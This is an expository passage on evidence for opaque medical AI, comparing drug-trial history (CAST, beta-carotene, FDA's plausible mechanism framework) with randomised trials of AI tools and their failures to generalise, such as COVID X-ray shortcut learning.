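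Networks are also easier to test than drugs. A developer can run the same case twice with one detail changed, or run a million old cases overnight, but nobody can give a patient the same pill twice in identical circumstances. Such testing can replace some of the missing layers if somebody thinks of the right detail to change, which was the difficulty with the pneumonia records.

Medicine accepts drugs with an unexplained step in how they work, but researchers usually know a good deal about what comes before and after that step.

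### Plausible mechanisms that misled doctors

Knowing most of the steps in how a treatment works can also create false confidence. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea with two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. The trial randomised only patients whose premature beats had already decreased on one of the drugs, so the treatment was having the effect doctors intended.

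The final report on these two drugs, published in 1991, covered 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months. Of the 755 who took a drug, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. Doctors were right that premature beats predict death and that the drugs suppress them, but they had not checked whether suppressing the beats prevents death. In damaged hearts, the drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythms.

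London's two cases went wrong at different points. In one, surgeons who favoured radical mastectomy assumed that breast cancer spreads outwards in an orderly way. Starting in 1971, an American trial assigned 1,665 women to radical mastectomy or less extensive treatment. After 25 years it had found no significant difference in survival, probably because in many women cancer cells had already spread through the body before surgery.

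Beta-carotene is a more awkward case, because its supporters had survey data as well as a theory. It counteracts molecules that can damage DNA, and people who ate more vegetables rich in it got less lung cancer. In the trial that London cites, which enrolled 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers, those who received beta-carotene and vitamin A had 28% more lung cancer and 17% more deaths. The mechanism and the survey data agreed but were both misleading, perhaps because people who eat more vegetables differ from others in many ways.

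### Whether a causal claim needs both kinds of evidence

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give mechanisms after failures like these. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and evidence that a mechanism connects the two. A correlation alone could be due to chance or a hidden common cause, and a mechanism alone could be too weak to matter or be cancelled out by another mechanism.

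Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of evidence-based medicine, replies that good comparative trials can be enough. Doctors had established that aspirin and general anaesthesia work long before anyone could describe how. Howick also accepts reasoning from mechanisms when the chain from treatment to outcome has no important gaps and takes account of the body's complexity. He thinks few chains meet this standard, and the one behind the arrhythmia drugs did not.

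Defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis answer the aspirin example by saying that doctors need evidence that a mechanism exists, but don't need to know its details. This makes the thesis easier to defend but also much weaker, because a well-run randomised trial is itself evidence that something in the treatment produced the result. The thesis then doesn't rule out using an unexplained AI tool that has done well in a trial.

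The stronger thesis still gets something right, as homeopathy shows. Some trials have favoured homeopathic remedies, but most scientists put these results down to chance or poor design, because many of the remedies are so dilute that they probably contain none of the original substance. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs, gives the statistical reason. The chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works depends partly on how likely it was to work before the trial, and knowledge of the mechanism can inform that estimate. Let p be this prior probability, α the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and power the chance that an effective one does. Then, among drugs that pass:

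share that are useless = α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + power × p]

The guidance gives 0.025 as a common value for α when testing only for benefit. The table applies the formula to a strong trial with 90% power and a weak one with 40%.

| Prior probability that the drug works | Useless drugs among those that pass a strong trial | Useless drugs among those that pass a weak trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 36% |
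| 50% | 3% | 6% |

If knowing the mechanism justifies raising the prior probability that a drug works from 10% to 50%, the share of useless drugs among those that pass falls by 17 percentage points for a strong trial and by 30 for a weak one. Knowing the mechanism therefore matters more when the trial evidence is weak. Among remedies with a prior probability of 0.1%, about 97% of those that passed even the strong trial would be useless.

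The formula doesn't determine what the prior should be. Cardiologists in the 1980s would probably have given the arrhythmia drugs a high one. It is safer to base the prior on how often similar reasoning has succeeded before. Because so many drugs fail in development, an ordinary plausible mechanism should count for little.

### Surrogate endpoints

Premature heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Drug companies still use surrogates because they can often measure them earlier or more precisely, which makes trials shorter or smaller. The FDA prefers endpoints that reflect how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", but it also accepts some surrogates. A validated surrogate, one already shown to predict clinical benefit, can support ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated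 approval, which lets a drug for a serious condition reach patients sooner while the company gathers further evidence.

The FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval based on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, a judgement that depends partly on what is thought to cause the disease. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in this way because the drug removed amyloid plaques from the brain. Trials had not clearly shown that aducanumab slowed patients' decline, and its maker discontinued it in 2024. Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, did slow decline modestly in a later trial, so the surrogate had some value. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval at least five years earlier. Later trials had shown a clinical benefit, such as longer survival, for 20 of them.

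A medical AI's score on a test set is also a surrogate if the aim is healthier patients. A mammogram model that finds more cancers probably helps women, because a doctor who sees the flag can order a biopsy and treat the cancer earlier. This part of the mechanism is understandable even when the network is not, but it can fail if the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

### Treatments too rare for an ordinary trial

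Some diseases affect so few people that a randomised trial is impossible. In November 2025 Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's commissioner and its head of biological products, proposed relying more on a "plausible mechanism" for such cases. Their example was a baby known as KJ, who had CPS1 deficiency, a rare inherited disorder that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood. Doctors treated him with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*, his team had shown in mice that the therapy edited 42% of liver cells.

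The FDA set out the details in draft guidance in February 2026, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. According to Fierce Biotech, a developer must identify the biological cause of the disease, aim the therapy at that cause or something close to it, and confirm that the therapy reached its target. Good records of how the disease progresses in untreated patients can serve as the comparison group. Trials should still be designed to show that patients benefit, for instance through fewer symptoms or slower decline. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* notes that the guidance creates no new approval pathway and leaves existing legal standards in force.

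These conditions rule out most of the mistakes behind the arrhythmia drugs. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, there are few steps between treatment and benefit, and researchers can check the edit directly. Unintended edits elsewhere in the genome remain a danger, and treating a handful of patients may not reveal them.

The framework relies on mechanism most heavily when a developer wants to treat further mutations. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA drafts new ultra-rare disease therapy guidance* quotes the agency as saying a well-supported mechanism could justify adding versions of a therapy for mutations that the original trial did not include. A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed in October. BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* explains the second draft's main tool, which is to set limits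 in advance on how a therapy may vary between patients. If a new version stays within those limits and laboratory tests show adequate safety and activity, the developer can add it without another clinical trial.

Makary and Prasad left the agency in spring 2026, but BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* reports that their successors are continuing the policy. The FDA is taking comments on the October draft until 27 November 2026. A broader initiative on evidence for rare diseases is open for comment until 11 December, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

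How far the framework should extend is disputed. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for therapies that suit only one or a few patients. They object that the 2025 proposal also mentioned common diseases, and that a senior FDA official later said the agency would not limit the framework to ultra-rare ones. They worry that it could inappropriately lower the agency's standards. The history of the arrhythmia drugs supports their concern, because heart attacks are common enough for a trial, and only a trial showed that the drugs were killing people.

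KJ's therapy did not need a large trial because researchers knew which fault it had to correct and could check that it did so. When nobody can follow how a neural network reaches its outputs, its developer has no comparable way to confirm that it relies on the right features, and retraining can change every weight at once. The rare-disease framework is therefore not a precedent for skipping a trial of such a network.

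## How a randomised trial replaces an explanation, for drugs and for AI tools

A randomised trial can show that a treatment works even when nobody knows how. Researchers must assign each patient by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group, then compare the outcomes of the two groups.

### What random assignment does

Statisticians give each patient two possible outcomes. Suppose recovery counts as 1 and failure to recover as 0. Y(1) is the outcome a patient would have with the drug, and Y(0) is the outcome the same patient would have without it. Nobody can observe both, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Researchers therefore estimate an average over all the patients:

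average effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E stands for expected value, or average. The first term is the share of patients who would recover if everyone took the drug, and the second is the share who would recover if nobody did.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half in a mild form and half in a severe form. Without the drug, 80% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones would recover; with it, 90% and 50% would. So E[Y(1)] is 0.70, E[Y(0)] is 0.60, and the average effect is 0.10, or ten percentage points. Now suppose doctors choose to give the drug to 400 of the severe cases but only 100 of the mild ones. The table compares what they would see with what a trial would show.

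| Who decides | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) | −14 points |
| Chance | 350 of 500 (70%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | +10 points |

If doctors choose who gets a drug, a helpful drug can look harmful because sicker patients are more likely to take it. Suppose instead that a coin toss assigns 1,000 patients, half with mild disease and half with severe, to get the drug or not. Each group then has about 250 mild and 250 severe cases, so its recovery rate is a fair estimate of what would happen if all 1,000 patients were treated the same way. The coin toss is also unrelated to age, genes and factors that nobody has thought of measuring, so researchers can compare the groups fairly without knowing what makes patients recover.

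The groups can still differ by chance, though less so in a larger trial. The result is also an average, so a ten-point gain could mean that the drug rescued 10 patients in every 100, or that it rescued 15 and harmed 5.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Random assignment makes the groups similar only at the start. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) concentrates on what can go wrong afterwards. If a doctor knows that a patient is taking a placebo and prescribes something extra to compensate, the trial will underestimate the drug's effect. Blinding prevents this by keeping patients, doctors or the people who assess the results from knowing who received which treatment.

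A trial compares a drug only with what the comparison group received, so a drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the drug doctors already use. Researchers also have to choose the main endpoint before they see the data. If they test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes and accept a 5% risk of a false positive on each, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

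### When the treatment is advice

In a trial of an AI tool, Y(1) is usually the patient's outcome when a clinician has the tool, and Y(0) is the outcome when the clinician works without it. The trial therefore tests the clinician and the tool together. If the clinician ignores the tool, the patient gets the same care either way.

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 randomised trials of AI for heart disease and stroke. The largest involved British general practices with 1,553,175 patients. Some practices received training and AI stethoscopes, which look for signs of heart disease in the heart's sounds and electrical activity. These practices diagnosed no more heart failure than the others (ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). One likely reason is low use: Imperial College London reported in 2025 that after a year, about 70% of the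 practices given the stethoscopes had stopped using them or used them only rarely.

The trial compared all the patients in the two groups of practices, whether or not a doctor had used the stethoscope on them. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of a health service handing out the tool, rather than the effect the algorithm could have if everyone used it. Comparing only the patients examined with the stethoscope would come closer to estimating the latter, but it would lose the protection of random assignment, because doctors tend to examine patients they are already worried about.

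The result also depends on which clinicians take part. Genin and Grote discuss an experiment in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with an AI's help. Less experienced doctors tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis, even when they had been confident in it, and benefited significantly. Experienced doctors usually changed their minds only when they were unsure, and gained little. In the rare cases when they gave up a confident diagnosis, following the AI tended to lead them to a wrong one. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore overstate how much the tool would help a department of senior ones.

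Early AI trials had many patients but few doctors, typically between four and eight. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two equal groups, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors land in the same group. The trial would then compare experience as much as technology. Genin and Grote prefer to assign each doctor's patients at random to care with or without the tool, so that each doctor is compared with herself. But a doctor who learns from the tool where to look may start looking there in her other patients too, which would make the tool seem less useful than it is.

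### The trouble with blinding a doctor

Doctors may also work harder because they know they are being compared with a machine. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. Doctors who have the tool could instead relax and rely on it.

Researchers tried to prevent both reactions in a 2020 trial of AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marked possible polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. For the comparison group, the researchers built a sham system that marked bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall. A second doctor watched the marks on another screen and pointed them out with a laser, so the examining doctor didn't know which system was running. Genin and Grote object that the trial compared doctors who had help with doctors who were distracted, which would make the AI look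 better than it was and put patients at needless risk. They suggest having a hidden human produce the alerts in the comparison group, or giving every doctor the AI but varying how much it helps.

Blinding doctors may also remove part of the effect a hospital needs to measure. A patient's expectations of a pill are usually a nuisance in a drug trial, but doctors will know they are using AI once a hospital buys it, and their reaction to it will affect patients. Blinding the people who judge the outcomes is easier to justify.

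Doctors' reactions to a tool also change over time. In a trial that lasts a few weeks, they may be unusually alert or may not yet know the tool's weaknesses. Genin and Grote therefore want longer trials, and they worry that junior doctors who depend on AI will never develop the skills of their seniors. Experienced doctors may lose skills they already have. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, an ordinary trial could make the tool's advantage appear to grow because the doctors' unaided work had got worse.

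Some problems with randomised trials are ethical. Researchers should randomise patients only when experts are uncertain which option is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. Outscoring doctors on old images often doesn't settle whether an AI tool is better, though its developers may believe it does. Genin and Grote cite an AI for childhood cataracts that had seemed to do better than doctors in an earlier study. In a randomised trial in Chinese clinics in 2019, it diagnosed about 87% of cases correctly, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

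Consent is harder to arrange when researchers randomise a whole clinic, because a patient who doesn't want an unexplained program to influence her doctor may have to go elsewhere. Trials can also be unfair. If a trial enrols few people from a group for whom the tool is less accurate, the average result may look good while those people bear the extra risk. Poor equipment can cause a similar bias. When Google Health tried an eye-screening AI in 11 Thai clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to read. Genin and Grote note that a trial that dropped patients with unreadable photographs would over-represent well-equipped clinics, and probably richer people.

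### Accurate tools and healthier patients

Even a tool that doctors trust may not improve anyone's health. If the tool affects patients only by changing their care, its average effect is:

share of patients whose care changes × average benefit of the change

Suppose an AI changes care for 50 patients in every 1,000, and one in five of them recovers as a result, giving 10 extra recoveries. If doctors ignore half of the advice, and the ignored half was as good as the rest, the number of extra recoveries falls to 5. If the changes are mostly unnecessary operations, the AI could do more harm than good even if every diagnosis is correct.

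The best-known early trial of an autonomous AI tool, reported by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, measured only accuracy. It tested a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a doctor reading the images. The trial, which was not randomised, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The researchers compared the AI's reading for each person with specialists' grading of a more thorough set of images. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

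That was a sensible way to measure accuracy, since the AI and the specialists judged the same eyes. The trial did not measure whether anyone kept their sight. Other randomised trials had already shown that laser treatment prevents severe vision loss in advanced retinopathy, so there was good reason to expect that patients the AI flagged would benefit if they were treated.

Wolf and colleagues tested part of that step in a 2024 trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist were examined. The comparison favoured the AI because its patients were already at the clinic. But only 64% of the patients it flagged then saw a specialist, and the rest would not have benefited from even a perfectly accurate result.

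Finding more disease can also cause harm. Most of the additional polyps the colonoscopy AI found were small, and doctors disagree about how much removing small polyps helps prevent cancer. Genin and Grote warn that once a doctor has seen such a polyp, further procedures are likely to follow, even if it would never have harmed the patient.

### What the MASAI trial found

The MASAI trial in Sweden, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening, came closer to measuring benefit. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI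 also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. These cancers were missed at screening or grew quickly, so a tool that found only harmless tumours would not reduce them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

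The trial did not establish a 12% cut, although AusDoc's headline treats this difference as one. The ratio between the rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to check that AI was not worse by more than a 20% margin. The top of the interval is just below that margin, so the trial met its aim.

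Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI also detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of only 11. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, but all of them raise the measured sensitivity. Longer follow-up, ideally including deaths, would help distinguish the two kinds.

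A screening programme short of radiologists already has good reason to consider the tool, since it did about as well on interval cancers with much less work. The evidence that it saves lives is weaker.

### How many trials measure patients' health

Few AI trials use an endpoint even as close to patients' health as MASAI's. Of the 31 cardiovascular trials that Ong and colleagues reviewed, 22 reported a significant benefit on their main endpoint, but most of these endpoints measured steps in care, such as the time taken to read a scan. Only three trials had what Ong and colleagues call a hard clinical endpoint, and all three favoured AI. The table lists these three first, then three large trials with other kinds of endpoint. A ratio below 1 means fewer events with AI.

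| AI tool and location | Randomised patients | Main endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on heart tracings, Taiwan | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | Ratio 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| Advice on treating stroke, China | 21,603, by hospital | New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within three months | Ratio 0.74 (0.58–0.93) |
| Guidance for treating an irregular heartbeat, Europe and US | 357 | Return of the irregular heartbeat within 12 months | Fewer recurrences |
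| Stethoscopes, UK | 1,553,175, by practice | New diagnoses of heart failure | Ratio 0.94 (0.86–1.02) |
| Reading heart tracings for weak pumping, US | 22,641, by care team | New diagnoses within 90 days | More diagnoses |
| Reading heart tracings for heart attacks, Taiwan | 43,234 | Time until doctors open the blocked artery | 14 minutes shorter |

Three successes out of three is encouraging but limited evidence. Ong and colleagues had too few trials to check whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished. They rated only seven of the 31 trials at low risk of bias, and the median follow-up was six months.

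The last row shows why an improved process may not be enough. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes another AI system that shortened treatment times for heart attacks but did not significantly reduce deaths and other serious cardiac events over the following year, even though opening a blocked artery sooner ought to help. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

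Reviews of other fields find a similar shortage. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies of AI tools that doctors had used on live cases or in a test of their reasoning. Care usually became faster or more thorough. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 positive results among 54 randomised trials across medicine. However, it classed diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, so a positive result does not always mean that patients became healthier.

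Most AI products have no such trial. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* describes a search for evidence on 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The researchers found three studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. They may have missed trials whose reports don't name the product, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

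The alerts tested in the Taiwanese trial are probably the closest AI counterpart to lithium. A neural network read patients' electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without, about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Taj and colleagues note that the benefit was concentrated among patients whom the algorithm classed as high-risk, which makes sense because the warnings were about them. The researchers acknowledged that they could not fully explain how the alerts had reduced deaths. But the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.99, where 1 would mean no effect, so the result only just excluded that possibility. Doctors should want a second trial before relying on the alerts as they rely on lithium.

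### What remains to be explained

After a successful trial, a hospital still has to decide what to copy. In an American trial with 598 sepsis patients, software flagged likely cases and automatically notified a pharmacist. Patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. The trial can't show how much of that improvement came from the software's prediction and how much from the message to the pharmacist, so a hospital that bought only the software might not get the same improvement.

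Genin and Grote therefore ask researchers to find the mechanism behind a benefit, meaning how the tool changed what staff did. Researchers can study this by watching and interviewing people, without looking inside the network. Like doctors' knowledge of lithium's dose and clearance, this knowledge helps people use the treatment properly, though it doesn't explain how the drug or the network works.

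Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, develop this idea into a general account of London's comparison. They call it a generative analogy, in which a method that succeeded in one field suggests a research strategy for another. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who in the 1950s treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. They don't think London's comparison proves that drug-style testing will work for AI.

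They want to borrow the method that gradually turns a promising molecule into a treatment. Drawing on earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, they argue that this process produces information as well as a drug. It establishes the dose, timing, patients and outcomes for which the molecule is useful. They call this combination an intervention ensemble. Outside those limits, the same molecule may be useless or dangerous.

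Their counterpart for AI is a "learning ensemble", with three parts. The first records the conditions under which developers built the system, including its data, equipment and intended users. The second covers performance, including results for subgroups and the reasons for the cut-off. The third states what the output is for, with evidence that it can serve that purpose. A good ensemble should give people reason to rely on the system where its developers tested it, and help them judge whether a new setting is similar enough.

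Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that transparency is redundant, because people can manage the risks of an opaque system without it. Much like London, they respond to the asthma rule by arguing that developers who had documented how hospitals treated patients with asthma would not have needed a simpler model.

Another of Ratti and Zuchowski's examples supports their conclusion less well. In 2020 researchers reported that machine learning could detect cancers from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Critics later showed that many of the supposed microbial sequences were probably human DNA that had contaminated the databases. One warning sign was that the models relied on microbes never before found in people, including some from extreme environments. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Ratti and Zuchowski rightly say that better records of the data would have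 raised doubts. But the reported accuracy had not revealed the problem, and the critics could recognise the strange microbes only because they could see which ones the models had used.

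## Why a result from one hospital may not hold in the next

A trial estimates how well a treatment works, on average, for the patients who took part. Doctors at another hospital want to know how well it will work for their own patients, who may be older or sicker. Random assignment doesn't help because it makes the groups within a trial similar to each other, but not to patients elsewhere.

### Carrying a result to new patients

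If researchers know how two populations differ, they can adjust for the difference. They divide patients into types, estimate the treatment's effect on each type, and average those effects using the new population's mix:

effect in the new population = sum over all types of (effect in that type × that type's share of the new population)

Suppose a drug prevents 2 deaths per 100 younger patients and 8 per 100 older ones. In a trial where three-quarters of the patients were younger, it would prevent 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 deaths per 100. A hospital where three-quarters of the patients are older can calculate, without running another trial, that the drug would prevent 6.5 deaths per 100 there.

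The calculation is right only if the drug has the same effect on each type of patient in both places. The trial must also have included every type the hospital treats, since a trial without anyone over 80 gives no figure for that group. And the researchers must have grouped patients by the characteristics that change the drug's effect. If the effect depends on kidney function, grouping patients by age will mislead a hospital whose older patients have unusually healthy kidneys.

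Shared human biology gives some reason to expect a drug's effect within each type of patient to stay the same, but biology varies too. Clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, works only after liver enzymes activate it. According to the drug's American label, about 2% of white patients and 14% of Chinese patients have a version of one enzyme that does this poorly. Because researchers know about the enzyme, they can count these patients as a separate type. Oral rotavirus vaccines also vary in effect, preventing more than 90% of severe rotavirus diarrhoea in countries where few children die, but closer to half in countries where many do. But researchers have proposed several reasons for this difference without settling on one, so they can't be sure which types to use.

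A model's overall accuracy is an average across the types of case it sees, so it changes with the mix. Suppose a mammogram model finds 95% of large tumours and 70% of small ones. At a hospital where four in five tumours are large, its sensitivity is 90%. At a hospital where four in five are small, its sensitivity is 75%, even though it finds the same share of each type at both.

Physics gives some reason to expect the accuracy within each type to hold, since a tumour absorbs X-rays in the same way everywhere. But the image also depends on the machine, its settings and how the radiographer positions the patient, all of which a hospital can change. Training also doesn't ensure that a network relies on the tumour rather than on some other feature of the image that happens to occur with cancer in the training data. Developers can therefore cite the physics of X-ray absorption only if they have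 some reason to think the network relies on the tumour.

### Do models travel worse than drugs?

Grote thinks London's comparison between drugs and AI fails when results are applied in a new setting. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups, he says, people often claim that its results carry over to ordinary practice, but a model's results may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city. Distribution shift can worsen the performance of any statistical model, but Grote considers deep networks particularly vulnerable because they use so many inputs.

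Drug effects vary between populations too, as the rotavirus vaccines show. Grote partly anticipates this objection, noting that philosophers dispute how far trial results extend. The difference between drugs and networks is probably one of degree, but it is still important. New equipment can change a network's accuracy, but it doesn't change how patients' livers process a drug. Pharmacologists also know the usual reasons why a drug's effect varies, such as age, kidney function, genes and other medicines, while network developers have no equally dependable list.

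Developers could try to avoid the problem by training a model on such varied data that it rarely meets anything new, or by removing misleading cues from the data. Grote doubts either would be enough alone. Medical data sets are often small, privacy rules limit sharing, and there are too many possible cues to remove them all.

Blackman and Veerapen reply to Grote that poor performance in new places reflects the quality of the algorithm and its training data, so developers can expose the problem by being open about how they built the model, without explaining its outputs. Blackman and Veerapen add that an explanation wouldn't guarantee good performance elsewhere, because a wrong answer can come with a reasonable-sounding explanation. Grote agrees that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, but he thinks opacity makes it harder for auditors to find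 out whether it will.

### Two ways for accuracy to fall

As in the mammogram example, the same model's flags are right less often where the disease is rarer. The share of flags that are right is called the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity when developers test it at a specialist hospital where prevalence is 20%. A general hospital where prevalence is 2% then buys the model. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients, first if sensitivity and specificity stay the same and then if sensitivity falls to 60%.

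| Setting | Patients with the disease | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist hospital | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| General hospital, same accuracy | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| General hospital, sensitivity of 60% | 20 | 12 | 98 | 11% |

The general hospital can predict the fall from 69% to 16% if it knows how common the disease is among its patients. It can't predict the fall in sensitivity this way, and its doctors might not notice it. The model would flag 110 patients instead of 116, and most flags would be false alarms either way. The six extra patients it missed would be among the 890 it cleared, whom doctors would have less reason to re-examine.

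### Chest X-rays and the letters in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that their networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks relied on.

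Like the earlier teams, DeGrave and colleagues took X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients with it from another. The negative X-rays came from an American hospital, which supplied 112,120 images. The positive ones came from an online collection of 408 images, many of them cropped from scientific papers. A network could therefore identify the positive images by any consistent difference between the collections, including the style of lettering.

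*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that the main network had an area under the curve of 0.99 on unseen images from the same two sources as its training images, but only 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Since 0.5 is no better than chance, the network had lost about half of its apparent ability. When the researchers trained it on the Spanish images and tested it on the others, the area fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Nine other network designs also did much worse on images from new sources.

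To look for the cause, the researchers used heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letter markers that radiographers add to show left and right. The researchers then swapped these markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping the markers had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

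This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in its training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts. Covering up the letters would therefore not have been enough to prevent shortcut learning.

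These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors could diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. But DeGrave's thesis describes the same kind of mistake in a skin cancer system approved for sale in Europe, which relied partly on the purple ink surgeons use to mark the skin.

The X-ray study partly supports Blackman and Veerapen's reply. Anyone who read that all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another could have predicted trouble. But networks trained on the Spanish images also failed in new places, even though those images had seemed safer because they came from a single region and the same research team had published them. Good records can show that a shortcut is possible, but not whether a network has taken one, or which one.

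### Dark rooms in Thailand

A model can also fail at a new site because it can't read the images it receives there. Google's eye-screening system had outperformed expert ophthalmologists in earlier tests, according to Grote. In the Thai clinics, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, partly because nurses often had to take them in rooms they couldn't darken properly. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean losing a day's work. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google, who reported these problems in 2020, also described slow internet connections that delayed results.

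An accuracy figure that counts only readable photographs would not reflect this problem. Suppose the system can't read the images of one in five patients and finds 90% of cases among the rest. It would find only 72 of every 100 people with the disease, and the other 28 would depend on reaching a specialist.

Later results in Thailand were much better. In 2022 Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 7,651 patients screened with a Google system at nine primary care sites. The system detected 91% of cases of vision-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The earlier difficulties therefore showed that a hospital needs to test the whole procedure, including the camera, the room and the referral, not that the technology couldn't work in Thai clinics.

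### The Epic sepsis model

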